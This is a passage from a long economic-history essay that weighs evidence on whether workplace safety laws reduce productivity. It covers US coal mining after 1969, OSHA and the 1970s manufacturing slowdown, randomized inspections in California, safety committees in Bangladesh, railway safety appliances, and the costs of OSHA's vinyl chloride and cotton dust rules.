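| Federal inspections | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Higher coal prices | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Wildcat strikes | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| More continuous mining | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Mine size and other factors | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Total predicted | −2.3 | −2.5 |
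| Actual change | −2.1 | −2.1 |

Inspections were the largest cause up to 1973. After that their effect shrank slightly, while prices and strikes became more important. The estimated effect of prices may include some of the Act's effect, since mines that need more labour per ton also have to charge more. Using the previous year's price reduces but doesn't eliminate this problem.

The table also starts too late to include the drop from 15.6 to 13.7 tons between 1969 and 1970. Baker and Stevenson attribute that drop largely to the Act, because mines had to change their methods and sometimes their layout. If the Act caused the whole drop, as well as the losses from inspections and continuous mining, it accounts for about 3.5 of the 4.0 tons lost by 1973 and about 3.2 of the 6.1 tons lost by 1975.

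Some of the 1970 drop might have happened without the Act, because mines near a disaster tend to become less productive in the second year after it. West Virginia employed 37 per cent of the country's underground mine labour in 1969. If Farmington reduced productivity in the state's mines by the 11 per cent that Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated, national productivity would have fallen by about 4 per cent in 1970, a third of the actual drop.

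States that already had strict mining laws lost as much productivity as the others, and so did companies that had reportedly met the new standards before 1969. Baker and Stevenson infer that enforcement caused much of the loss, since an inspection disrupts work even in a mine that obeys the rules. But the same results would also appear if the Act had little effect and something else lowered productivity everywhere. For the years before 1973, the surface mines are evidence against this second explanation, because a cause that affected all coal mining should have lowered their productivity too.

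Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reached a similar conclusion about timing. GAO's *Low Productivity in American Coal Mining* (1981) drew on a large database of mines and interviews with staff at 44 of them. It concluded that federal safety regulation was a primary cause of the decline in underground productivity between 1970 and 1973 but mattered less afterwards. It found no sign that worsening geology was to blame. For the whole period, GAO blamed safety regulation, poor labour relations and the 1974 contract. Oak Ridge Associated Universities' *Coal mine labor productivity*, a review of the research, lists the Act, work stoppages, the 1974 contract and shortages of workers as causes.

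Henderson's estimate of the Act's effect is larger. He fitted a straight line to output per worker per day from 1953 and found that output from 1970 to 1973 averaged 4.9 tons below that line, a shortfall of more than a quarter. He did not adjust for the 1971 strike or for prices, so his figure includes their effects. He also assumed that productivity would otherwise have kept rising at its earlier pace.

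According to Baker and Stevenson, a 1978 draft by the economists George Neumann and Jon Nelson used national figures for 1950 to 1976 and found no statistical evidence that the Act had affected productivity or safety. But their published article, *Safety regulation and firm size* (1982), concludes that the Act did contribute to the decline. National figures give only one observation a year, which makes it very hard to separate the Act's effects from those of strikes and prices.

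The most defensible estimate is that by 1973 the Act had lowered underground productivity by about a fifth, and perhaps by as much as a quarter. That loss is far larger than any found for the British, German or earlier American laws, but it is only about half of the total decline by 1975.

### Deaths prevented, and what they cost

Underground mining became much safer. The death rate fell from an average of 0.90 per 100,000 shifts in the 1960s to 0.38 in 1973 and 0.32 in 1976. Among all coal miners, deaths fell from 260 in 1970 to 16 in 2014, according to MSHA, although those counts aren't adjusted for changes in the number of miners.

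Henderson thought the fall in deaths per hour was misleading. If miners spend two hours of an eight-hour shift on safety tasks that carry no risk, deaths per hour fall by a quarter even though cutting coal is as dangerous as before. He preferred deaths per ton, and found that they had fallen no faster than their earlier trend.

His objection can explain only part of the improvement. Output per shift fell by 25 per cent between 1969 and 1973, so extra hours without any risk would have lowered deaths per shift by about 25 per cent. Some of the extra work, such as roof bolting, was itself risky, so the effect would have been smaller. Deaths per shift actually fell by 41 per cent, even though 1969 had been an unusually safe year. *Evaluating the impacts of the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*, a study from the Tennessee Valley Authority, also concluded that the Act had reduced the rate of fatal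 injuries.

The evidence on other injuries is weaker. In 1972 the government began counting injuries that kept miners off work for less time, so figures from before and after that year aren't comparable.

Henderson estimated that the Act cost $434 million a year in 1976 dollars. Nearly all of this was the cost of an extra 0.18 hours of labour per ton, which he attributed entirely to the Act. He left out the cost of new equipment, for which he had no good data.

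The estimate of lives saved depends on how many miners would have died without the Act. If the death rate per shift had stayed at its 1960s average, about 290 underground miners would have died in 1976 instead of 104, and each life saved would have cost about $2.3 million. This overstates the lives saved, because mines would have needed fewer shifts without the Act. Henderson's trend for deaths per ton implies that the Act saved about 24 lives in 1973, at a cost of $18 million each. This understates the lives saved, because the trend assumes that output per shift would have kept rising, and that rise was largely why deaths per ton had fallen before the Act.

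In both calculations, the cost exceeds the value Henderson placed on a life, which was $176,000 in 1967 dollars, or about $300,000 in 1976. He based that value on the extra wages workers in other industries earned for dangerous jobs. But neither calculation includes black lung, which was one of the main reasons for the law. The disease takes many years to develop, so nobody could yet measure what the dust limits had achieved. Because the calculations leave out the main health benefit, they can't show whether the Act was worthwhile.

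Baker and Stevenson argue that part of the coal industry's high productivity in the 1960s was possible because the industry and its customers weren't paying for injuries, black lung and damaged land. The Act moved some of those costs into the price of coal, so they could show up in the productivity figures.

### Recovery under the same law

Baker and Stevenson doubted in 1979 that underground productivity would return to its 1969 level without better technology or a change in the law. The law didn't become easier to satisfy, and in 1977 Congress added compulsory safety training for new miners and annual refresher courses. Productivity still began to recover within about a year.

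*Sources of Productivity Growth in the American Coal Industry 1972–95* (Ellerman, Stoker and Berndt, 2001) provides the best evidence on the recovery. It uses the government's records of output and hours for every American coal mine, and measures output by heat content because a ton of western coal gives less heat than a ton from Appalachia. By this measure, national output per hour fell from 2.0 standard tons in 1972 to 1.6 in 1978, then rose to 4.9 in 1995.

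Part of that rise came from the growth of huge surface mines in Wyoming and Montana, so Ellerman and colleagues also measured productivity within eleven groups of mines, divided by region and mining method. Within these groups, productivity fell more steeply and recovered more slowly than it did overall.

| Period | National average, change per year | Average within groups of similar mines, change per year |
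|---|---|---|
| 1972–78 | −3.3% | −7.0% |
| 1978–95 | +6.5% | +5.4% |

Productivity in all eleven groups fell until the late 1970s or early 1980s, then rose. Some of these groups were surface mines, so rules written for underground mines can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier draft, Ellerman and colleagues say that safety laws, land-restoration laws and the oil shocks together do not fully explain the pattern. Coal prices rose in the 1970s as productivity fell, then fell in the 1980s as productivity rose. This fits Baker and Stevenson's emphasis on prices, although higher productivity would itself have made coal cheaper.

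The recovery is strong evidence against a lasting effect on growth. Underground output per shift grew by about 5.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 1969. After 1978, average growth within groups was almost the same, at 5.4 per cent a year, even though the law was stricter. The two measures differ slightly, because the second includes surface mines and counts hours instead of shifts. But such a fast recovery would be hard to explain if the Act had permanently slowed growth by even two percentage points a year.

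Darmstadter calculated in *Productivity Change in U.S. Coal Mining* (1997) that labour productivity in coal grew by slightly over 4 per cent a year over 45 years, including the bad decade. The publisher's summary, *Productivity Changes in U.S. Coal Mining*, describes the interruption caused by regulation and labour unrest as limited in duration.

Productivity may still have stayed below its pre-1969 trend. By the lower of Ellerman and colleagues' estimates, productivity in 1995 was 1.65 times its 1972 level. If underground mines shared fully in that gain, they produced about a quarter more per worker in 1995 than in 1969. But if output per shift had kept growing at 5.3 per cent a year after 1969, it would have reached almost 24 tons by 1977, nearly three times the actual figure. Returning to that growth rate after 1978 wouldn't have closed the gap.

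Even without the Act, productivity probably wouldn't have kept growing that fast. Much of the growth before 1969 came from the spread of continuous mining, which had levelled off by 1970, and GAO found that innovation in coal mining had slowed in the late 1960s, before the Act took effect. Later gains had to come from other methods, such as modern longwall machines, which shear coal from a long face while steel shields hold up the roof above the crew. But GAO also found that slow government approval was delaying new equipment that would have raised output without making mines less safe, and it urged MSHA to speed up approvals.

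## OSHA and the slowdown in American manufacturing

OSHA began work in 1971, and from 1973 output per hour in American factories grew at less than half its earlier rate. The best-known estimate is that OSHA caused about 18 per cent of the slowdown. The true share was probably smaller, and at least part of the loss seems to have been one-time.

### What slowed down, and when

Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 3.0 per cent a year from 1958 to 1969, 4.0 per cent from 1969 to 1973 and only 1.3 per cent from 1973 to 1980, according to official figures that Gray quotes. Total factor productivity in the average manufacturing industry rose by almost 1 per cent a year until 1973, then fell by about 0.7 per cent a year.

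Across the whole economy, the slowdown started earlier. Kendrick estimated that output per unit of labour in American business grew by 3.5 per cent a year between 1948 and 1966, 2.1 per cent between 1966 and 1973, and 1.1 per cent between 1973 and 1978. More than half of the decline in growth came in the 1966–1973 period, and OSHA existed for only the last two or three years of that period.

People suspected regulation of causing the slowdown because of its timing. Crandall noted in 1980 that OSHA, the EPA and the federal agencies for car safety and consumer products all originated between 1969 and 1972. But the 1970s also brought the oil embargo, a recession, a commodity boom and almost three years of price controls. Crandall thought it naive to blame the slowdown on any one of these.

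The slowdown also reached industries that the new rules barely affected. Between 1965–73 and 1973–78, growth in output per hour fell from 3.0 to 0.4 per cent a year in trade and from 1.9 to 0.5 per cent in services. In manufacturing, it fell only from 2.4 to 1.7 per cent in the series Crandall used.

Within manufacturing, the pattern is more consistent with regulation having slowed productivity growth. Crandall identified a group of industries, mainly paper, chemicals, oil refining and metals, that produced about 15 per cent of manufacturing's value added but accounted for 65 per cent of its investment in pollution control and more than 40 per cent of its investment in worker safety. Growth in output per hour in these industries fell from 4.2 per cent a year in 1959–73 to 0.8 per cent in 1973–77, while in the rest of manufacturing it fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent.

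The heavily regulated group slowed by 3.4 points and the rest by 0.7. If regulation caused the whole 2.7-point difference, it lowered manufacturing productivity growth by about 0.4 points a year (15 per cent of 2.7), out of a total slowdown of 1.1 points. OSHA would account for only part of those 0.4 points, because the EPA also regulated these industries. The oil price probably contributed too, since refineries, smelters and paper mills use a great deal of energy. Regulation may also have slowed the other industries a little, which this calculation leaves out.

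Crandall looked for signs that firms had bought scrubbers and guards instead of productive machinery, the usual explanation for such an effect, but found none. The capital stock of the heavily regulated industries, excluding pollution equipment after 1973, grew by 3.2 per cent a year in 1973–76, hardly less than the 3.5 per cent of 1959–73. He warned against reading much into three such turbulent years. Still, if these industries kept adding productive machinery at nearly the old rate, a shortage of machinery can't explain why their productivity growth collapsed.

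### Adding up the bills

The economist Edward Denison estimated how much labour and capital businesses had diverted to pollution control and worker safety, and how much output those resources would otherwise have produced. By Gray's account, Denison found that regulation reduced productivity growth by 0.35 percentage points a year in 1972–75. A later Denison study put the figure at 0.15 points for 1973–81.

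The estimate shrank because compliance costs lower growth only while they are rising as a share of all costs, as Gray's formula shows. Crandall reports that the environmental part of Denison's estimate was 0.22 points in 1975 but averaged 0.08 points a year from then until 1978, because spending on pollution control was rising more slowly.

Even the higher figure leaves most of the slowdown unexplained. Denison tried to explain a fall of 2.17 percentage points in TFP growth. After he allowed for regulation and every other cause he could measure, 1.68 points remained.

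Gray's data allow a similar rough calculation for OSHA alone. In the average industry, firms' annual investment in worker safety equalled about 0.26 per cent of the value of their capital stock, and capital made up about 26 per cent of their costs. If OSHA caused all of this investment and none of the equipment wore out, the safety share of the capital stock would rise by about 0.26 percentage points a year, and measured TFP growth would be about 0.07 points lower (0.26 × 0.26).

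The real effect of safety equipment must have been smaller than 0.07 points, because firms had bought some before OSHA existed. Safety accounted for about 3 per cent of manufacturing investment in most years between 1973 and 1980, with no upward trend. But the 0.07 figure excludes safety officers' wages and any output firms lost by working more slowly.

Companies' reported compliance costs can also be too high or too low. Crandall gives the example of a steelmaker that rebuilds its coke ovens. The new ovens release fewer hazardous particles, which helps both neighbours and workers, so the firm might report the same investment as pollution control in one survey and worker safety in another. A detailed accounting study of 48 large firms implied that pollution-control investment was 14 to 20 per cent below the government's estimate.

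Adding up costs also leaves out any further loss of production. *Environmental Regulation And Manufacturing Productivity At The Plant Level* compared American plants between 1979 and 1985 and found that an extra dollar of pollution-control costs was associated with a TFP loss worth $3 to $4. If the same ratio applied to all the spending Denison counted, his later estimate would rise from 0.15 points to between 0.45 and 0.6. But that ratio is probably too high, because Gray and Shadbegian found smaller losses when they followed the same plants over time.

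### Comparing 450 industries

Gray tested whether the industries under the most pressure from regulators had also slowed the most, so he didn't have to rely on cost reports alone. For each of 450 manufacturing industries, he subtracted average TFP growth in 1959–69 from average TFP growth in 1973–78. Because this compares each industry with its own past, it doesn't matter that some industries always grow faster than others. In the average industry, annual TFP growth fell by 1.46 percentage points between the two periods.

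Gray measured the burden of pollution control by its running costs, which the Census Bureau collected from about 20,000 plants. No survey of that quality covered safety costs, so he used OSHA's inspection rate, counted by employees. He assumed that heavily inspected industries also spent more on compliance.

His regression predicts that an industry with no inspections and no pollution costs would have slowed by 0.89 points. He attributes the other 0.57 points, or 39 per cent of the slowdown, to regulation, with about 0.26 points a year due to OSHA and about 0.31 to pollution control.

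*Regulation and Productivity in the Quebec Manufacturing Sector* (Dufour, Lanoie and Patry, 1995) reports that the combined share in Gray's 1987 article was about 30 per cent. The table shows how the shares in his 1984 paper vary with how he set up the comparison. The last row follows from his coefficients.

| What the regression includes | Share of slowdown due to OSHA inspections | Share due to pollution control |
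|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | 25% | – |
| Pollution costs only | – | 25% |
| Both | 18% | 21% |
| Both, allowing for energy and capital use | 21% | 15% |
| Both, without the twelve most heavily regulated industries | 31% | 20% |

OSHA's estimated share of the slowdown falls from 25 to 18 per cent when the regression includes pollution costs, because the industries that OSHA inspected most also tended to have high pollution costs. The share rises to 31 per cent when the most extreme industries are left out, because the link between inspections and slower productivity growth levels off at high inspection rates. The most inspected quarter of industries had almost three times the inspection rate of the next quarter, but their TFP fell only slightly faster in 1973–78, by 1.25 per cent a year compared with 1.04 per cent. TFP barely changed in the less inspected half.

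Compliance costs might produce this pattern, since a factory that already meets the standards has little more to spend, however often inspectors return. But some other difference between the two halves of American manufacturing might also produce it.

### Why Gray's estimate may be too high

Inspections and pollution costs together explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much industries slowed. The estimate could still be right, because productivity in a single industry varies for many reasons and a small cause can be real. But other influences were far stronger, and if even one of them happened to affect the most inspected industries most, it could have produced Gray's result even if OSHA had no effect. The estimate is also imprecise. By the usual statistical standard, OSHA's effect could be anything from almost nothing to about half a percentage point a year.

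Gray also found that inspectors went more often to industries with high injury rates, strong unions and large plants. His estimate for inspections hardly changed when he controlled for energy use, changes in employment growth and whether an industry's productivity growth had already been slowing in the 1960s. Those controls would not capture worsening labour relations, which damaged coal mining in the same years and could have damaged other unionised industries too.

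Gray's one direct measure of safety spending came from an annual survey in which the publisher McGraw-Hill asked a few hundred large firms how much of their investment went to worker safety. Contrary to the result from inspections, industries that invested more in safety slowed slightly less than others (a correlation of 0.14). They also had slightly lower inspection rates, which undermines the assumption that inspections are a good guide to compliance costs.

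The survey is poor evidence that safety spending helped productivity. Few firms answered the safety question, and Gray judged the data unsatisfactory. Industries that were doing well may have had more money to spend on safety.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Gray's estimate of 0.26 points a year is almost four times the 0.07 points that safety equipment could have taken off growth, on generous assumptions. Extra staff and slower work would have to account for the rest. They did reduce productivity in the coal mines, where the 1969 Act required crews to stop their machines for methane checks. Such an effect is harder to believe in the average factory, since OSHA inspected only about one workplace in ten each year.

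### A one-time loss

Gray reported some evidence that the loss came from a one-time adjustment to the rules, in which case the long-run effect would be smaller than his main estimate. If OSHA lowered TFP growth by 0.26 percentage points a year from 1973 to 1978 and had no effect on growth afterwards, productivity would have stayed about 1.3 per cent below the level expected without OSHA.

*OSHA, EPA regulations, and productivity in U.S. manufacturing industries*, using data up to 2005, found weaker effects in later periods. These findings also point to a one-time loss, since the rules stayed in force while their apparent effect on growth faded, as in coal.

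If the loss of 1.3 per cent was real, it confirms the second premise of the case against safety laws, that compliance raises the inputs needed per unit of output. It gives little support to the fifth premise, that safety laws slow invention, because a lasting decline in invention would have kept growth low in the later periods too.

### Other studies of the slowdown

Gregory Christainsen and Robert Haveman related annual productivity to measures of all federal regulation. Dufour and colleagues report the result as a loss of 0.27 points a year in manufacturing labour productivity between 1958 and 1977, and Gray reports it as about 20 per cent of the slowdown. Like the page counts that Dawson and Seater used, these measures are national totals, so they can't separate OSHA's effect from that of other federal regulation.

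The economist F. M. Scherer estimated that investment in pollution control and worker safety together lowered productivity growth by 0.19 to 0.27 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant. Crandall tried to isolate the effect of safety spending by comparing manufacturing industries, but he got no clear answer because the McGraw-Hill survey grouped industries too broadly. He concluded from his review of the evidence that studies had suggested regulation was to blame but had not proved it.

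| Study | Regulation covered | Slower productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Denison, 1972–75 | Pollution and worker safety | 0.35 |
| Denison, 1973–81 | Pollution and worker safety | 0.15 |
| Christainsen and Haveman, 1958–77 | All federal regulation | 0.27 |
| Scherer | Pollution and worker safety | 0.19–0.27 (not significant) |
| Gray, 1973–78 | Pollution and worker safety | 0.57 |
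| Gray, 1973–78 | OSHA only | 0.26 |

The studies measure productivity differently and cover different parts of the economy, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but Gray's combined estimate is well above the others. He summed up the earlier research as attributing about 10 per cent of the slowdown to regulation of all kinds. OSHA's share would have been smaller, because much of that research concerned pollution.

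### Quebec

Nearly all these studies measured safety regulation as a single quantity, usually spending or inspections. Dufour and colleagues, who compared TFP growth in 19 Quebec manufacturing industries between 1985 and 1988, could separate five kinds of pressure: inspections, fines, compulsory prevention programmes, workers' refusals to do dangerous tasks, and "protective reassignment", which let a pregnant worker move to a safer job in the same firm if a doctor certified that her current job could harm her.

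Productivity grew more slowly in industries with more protective reassignments, but faster in industries with more prevention programmes and heavier fines. Dufour and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to find that safety regulation might have raised productivity growth.

They suggest that it could, because a worker may know about a hazard that the manager has never noticed and have no good way of getting it fixed. The law required firms with more than twenty employees in the fifteen most dangerous industries to adopt prevention programmes, which joint committees of workers and managers carried out. If the committees passed on what workers knew and accidents fell, the firm would save on stoppages, breakages and training replacements. The negative result for reassignments also makes sense, because moving someone out of a job she knows reduces output at once, while the main benefit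 goes to her and her child.

The sample is too small to provide strong evidence, because the regression estimates about thirty coefficients, including a separate one for almost every industry, from only 57 observations. Three years of changes are also too few to distinguish a one-time gain in productivity from a lasting increase in its growth rate.

The study is mainly a reason for caution about the American estimates. If one kind of safety rule can raise productivity while another lowers it, the average effect estimated for OSHA will depend on which rules inspectors were enforcing.

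### Did OSHA inspections make factories safer?

Gray's 1984 paper found no significant safety benefit from the inspections to offset a loss of output. Injury rates had risen more in the industries with more safety inspections. This could have happened because OSHA sent its inspectors to industries that were becoming more dangerous, so the pattern is weak evidence about whether inspections prevented injuries.

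Studies of individual plants had different results. In *Health, safety, and environmental regulation*, Gray describes work with John Scholz in which plants that OSHA penalised had 22 per cent fewer injuries over the next few years. Inspections without a penalty had little or no effect, and larger fines reduced injuries no more than small ones did. Gray and Scholz think a penalty works by drawing managers' attention to safety. If so, it can work without a large fine or much lost output.

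The benefit of OSHA inspections seems to have shrunk over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimate that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 15 per cent in 1979–85, 8 per cent in 1987–91 and 1 per cent in 1992–98. They tested several explanations, including changes in plant size and inspection type, and none accounted for the decline. Perhaps factories had already fixed the hazards that were easiest to fix. Estimates of costs and benefits from OSHA's first decade may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of its inspections today.

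### California's random inspections

The California study by Levine and colleagues avoids much of this trouble because the state chose workplaces to inspect at random between 1996 and 2006. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent. Levine and colleagues took these figures from workers' compensation claims, not from the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

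Levine and colleagues didn't have the list from which California drew its random sample, so they matched each inspected firm with a similar one in the same industry and region. This isn't quite a true experiment, so the Department of Labor's review of the study rates its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The review also notes that injuries, sales and employment had been following similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

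By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The next table gives the estimated effects of inspection on the firms' growth, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in the last column.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
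| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

These figures are good evidence that a random inspection doesn't ruin a firm or eliminate many jobs, but much weaker evidence about productivity. Taken literally, they imply that sales per employee fell by about 2.4 per cent, since employment rose by more than sales. But the range for sales is so wide that sales per employee could just as well have risen. A loss of about 1.3 per cent of TFP, the whole effect that Gray's estimate implies for OSHA, would be far too small to detect in these figures.

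Levine and colleagues also estimated employers' savings. Lower injury costs saved the average firm about $6,600 a year in workers' compensation, or roughly 0.3 per cent of payroll. In an insurer's survey, most business executives thought that each dollar of such costs came with another two to five dollars in lost production, retraining and damaged equipment. On that basis, an inspection saved $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, or 0.9 to 1.7 per cent of payroll a year. Savings of that size could pay for a good deal of compliance, but most of the estimated total rests on the executives' guesses.

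In his testimony to Congress on the study, Levine argued that if the rules had been expensive and useless, enforcing them would have hurt firms without reducing injuries, but the opposite happened. This is a fair argument about rules that firms had neglected until they were inspected, but not about rules that every firm already obeyed. Levine also acknowledged that the study couldn't measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that are never inspected.

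### Safety committees in Bangladesh

An experiment in Bangladesh measured output per hour directly. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 garment workers, the government required every factory with at least fifty workers to set up a safety committee of workers and managers. Most factories ignored the law. By mid-2017, only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision had a committee, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*.

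A group of 29 foreign clothing buyers, including Walmart and Gap, decided to enforce the requirement on their suppliers. They couldn't reach every factory at once, so the economist Laura Boudreau chose at random which of 84 factories would go first. Forty-one received a short training course and six months of close monitoring, while the other 43 waited. Her paper, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, reports what happened over most of a year.

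The committees became more active. Towards the end of the programme, 56 per cent of participating factories had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent of those still waiting to join. Conditions on the factory floor improved slightly, with more workers using properly guarded machines and wearing protective equipment. In the 62 factories whose clinics kept usable records, about 15 per cent fewer workers sought medical care each day, although this result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

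Boudreau measured labour productivity as physical output per hour worked, so price changes couldn't distort it. Productivity was 8 to 11 per cent higher in the factories with stronger committees. Much of that gap came from one factory in the waiting group that partly shut down for three months. Without that factory, the difference was 4 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance, but the data still rule out a productivity loss of more than about 2 to 3 per cent. Wages, employment and the prices of exported clothes didn't change significantly.

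This is stronger evidence than California's that enforcing a safety law need not lower output per hour. But the law concerned committees, which take up only a few hours of meetings and inspections. The buyers had separately demanded building repairs, many of them expensive, and the stronger committees did not speed those up. The experiment therefore can't show how productivity changes when a law forces a factory to rebuild its stairwells or slow its machines.

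The programme improved compliance and safety mainly in factories that already had good management practices, such as regular production meetings with workers. In badly managed factories, safety didn't improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because the programme had raised hopes that the factories couldn't meet. The American Engineering Council had suspected something similar in 1928, when it credited good managers with both safety and output.

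Boudreau's last visits came nine or ten months after the first. By then the waiting factories had started to improve their own committees, because they knew the buyers would get to them next, and the gap in safety had narrowed. Productivity still did not differ significantly between the two groups. An experiment this short could detect a sudden drop of 2 or 3 per cent in output per hour, but a drag on growth of a quarter of a percentage point a year would take a decade to add up to that much.

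## Whether safety rules slow or redirect invention

The fifth premise, that safety laws slow invention, is the only one that could turn a small cost into a large one over decades. In several well-documented cases, compliance cost firms far less than forecast, sometimes because of a new invention. The most detailed evidence that regulation deters invention comes from France and concerns rules that cover much more than safety.

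### Induced innovation and the Porter hypothesis

Induced innovation is invention prompted by a new cost or constraint and aimed at reducing it. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that changes in the price of labour or materials prompt such inventions. Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, describe how English mill owners facing a spinners' strike hired the inventor Richard Roberts, who patented the self-acting mule in 1825. A safety law could have a similar effect if it made labour more expensive, as German accident premiums did, or shortened the working day, as happened in the British mills that ran their spindles faster after 1847.

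The Porter hypothesis, named after the business economist Michael Porter, is the stronger claim that a well-designed rule can prompt improvements worth more than the rule costs. Suppose a rule would cost a factory $100,000 a year with existing equipment, and a new process reduces this to $25,000. That is induced innovation, but the Porter hypothesis holds for this factory only if the process also saves more than $25,000 a year in labour or materials, after deducting development costs.

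The standard objection is that a firm doesn't need a law to make it adopt a profitable process. This is less convincing if managers don't know how much a change would earn, or if the change is profitable only when other firms make it too. If the firm would have found the process five years later anyway, the law accounts for only five years of savings.

### Brakes and couplers on American railways

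In the 1880s, American brakemen stopped freight trains by turning hand brakes on the roofs of moving cars. To join two cars, a man stepped between them and guided a link into place. In 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993). The railways mostly opposed safety legislation, arguing that it would be expensive and make their operations less efficient.

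The main inventions came before the federal law. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer brake every car from the locomotive by releasing air from a pipe that ran the length of the train. By 1889 more than nine-tenths of passenger cars had it, but less than 8 per cent of freight cars did, according to figures in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984). One reason was that the front cars of a long freight train braked well before the rear ones, which caused violent shocks. Westinghouse fixed this in 1887 with a wider pipe and a new valve.

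The other reason was that railways exchanged freight cars, so a company that bought brakes for its own cars still had to haul other companies' cars without them. Couplers had the same problem. Less than 8 per cent of railway equipment had automatic couplers in 1889, according to Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, and about a quarter had them by 1893. If cars with automatic couplers had been mixed at random with the rest, only one coupling in sixteen (¼ × ¼) would have joined two of them. At the other fifteen, a man might still have had to step between the cars.

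The standard objection to the Porter hypothesis is weak here, because each company's gain depended on what the others did. Railways that exchanged fewer cars, or could coordinate, adopted air brakes sooner. Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for western companies to act together. By 1891, 75 to 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to Stanford University's *Chapter 7*, a set of notes to a railway history.

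The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers on all cars in interstate traffic, and enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control it without hand brakes. It also let companies that had complied refuse badly equipped cars from connecting lines. The deadline was the start of 1898, but many railways blamed the depression of the 1890s for delays and won extensions until August 1900. By 1910 about 99 per cent of freight cars had train brakes, and about 99 per cent of equipment had automatic couplers.

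The next table uses McDonald's counts of trainmen killed and injured while coupling and uncoupling cars.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed per thousand | Injured per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1905 | 265,175 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The death rate from coupling was no lower in 1893 than in 1889, although the share of equipment with automatic couplers had roughly tripled. Trains still mixed old and new couplers, which may explain why. The rate then fell sharply in 1894, years before the deadline, so the depression may have helped by reducing traffic. But the rate stayed low when traffic recovered. Aldrich's figures show that between 1889 and 1901 it fell by 55 per cent in the United States and by 21 per cent in Britain, so the new couplers probably caused much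 of the American decline.

Air brakes and stronger couplers also let railways run heavier and faster trains. Webb thought that very heavy freight trains were unsafe at almost any speed without air brakes, and that the old link-and-pin coupler was too weak for the heavy cars of his day. The heavier, faster trains may have caused some deaths. By Aldrich's figures, deaths from coupling and braking fell by 2.2 per thousand trainmen between 1889 and 1901, but deaths from all other causes rose from 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand. Busier tracks could also explain that rise.

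The gain in productivity was probably modest. Usselman reports that the economic historian Albert Fishlow found that air brakes brought much smaller gains than other innovations such as steel rails, and thought railways had acted rationally in delaying the brakes. Usselman replies that managers at the time didn't fully understand how profitable the brakes would be. The Act mainly spread devices that inventors had already developed. It may have brought forward some gains in output, but it is weak evidence that safety laws prompt invention. Even before the Act, adoption wasn't wholly voluntary, since several states had passed railway safety laws by the mid-1880s and the railways could see that Congress might follow.

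### Vinyl chloride and cotton dust

OSHA's 1970s rules on two workplace hazards are the usual examples of regulation that cost less than expected. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares the forecasts with what happened.

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer. In 1974 OSHA cut the permitted exposure, averaged over an eight-hour shift, from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry argued that this limit was impossible to meet, and OSHA's consultant agreed. The consultant put the total cost at about $1 billion, including replacement of lost production capacity. The industry spent between $228 million and $278 million, and the main producers complied fully within eighteen months.

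People had discussed most of the measures, such as sealing leaks and improving ventilation, before the rule. But within a year a company began selling a new "stripping" process, which nobody had foreseen, that improved the production of PVC resin and reduced workers' exposure to the gas. The timing makes this a good candidate for induced innovation. It doesn't confirm the Porter hypothesis, because the industry's costs still rose and its capacity fell slightly.

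Cotton dust causes a disabling lung disease. In 1978 OSHA cut the dust limit for yarn-making from 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre to 200, with looser limits for weaving and other work. It forecast that textile manufacturers would spend $280.3 million a year to comply, in 1982 dollars, but they spent about $82.8 million. The share of textile workers with the disease fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent.

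OSHA had based its forecast on fitting hoods and filters to old machines, but many mills rebuilt or replaced the machines instead. The new equipment gave off less dust, ran faster, needed fewer workers and made better cloth. But the Office of Technology Assessment attributes this modernisation to growing foreign competition, so the rule does not account for all of the extra output.

The low compliance cost also depends on how much of the spending on new machinery is attributed to the rule. Suppose a mill spent $1 million on a spinning frame that met the dust limit, but would have bought it anyway. The rule cost the mill nothing and added nothing to its output. If the mill bought the frame five years early because of the rule, the compliance cost includes the expense of buying early, and the benefit includes five years of faster spinning. The record doesn't show how many mills were in each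 position.

### Rules that cost money or blocked a device

People often cite vinyl chloride and cotton dust because the forecasts were so wrong. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), an online catalogue of failed warnings about regulation, recommends the government review for these two examples. The review covers eight of the roughly eighty rules OSHA had issued, usually in only one or two of the industries each rule affected. The eight weren't a random sample, and the accounts of vinyl chloride, cotton dust and ethylene oxide rely on earlier studies. But the eight include some failures, which makes the review more useful than a list of successes.

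| Rule and industry | OSHA's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, 1978: smelters that recycle scrap | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million, but most plants still over the limit |
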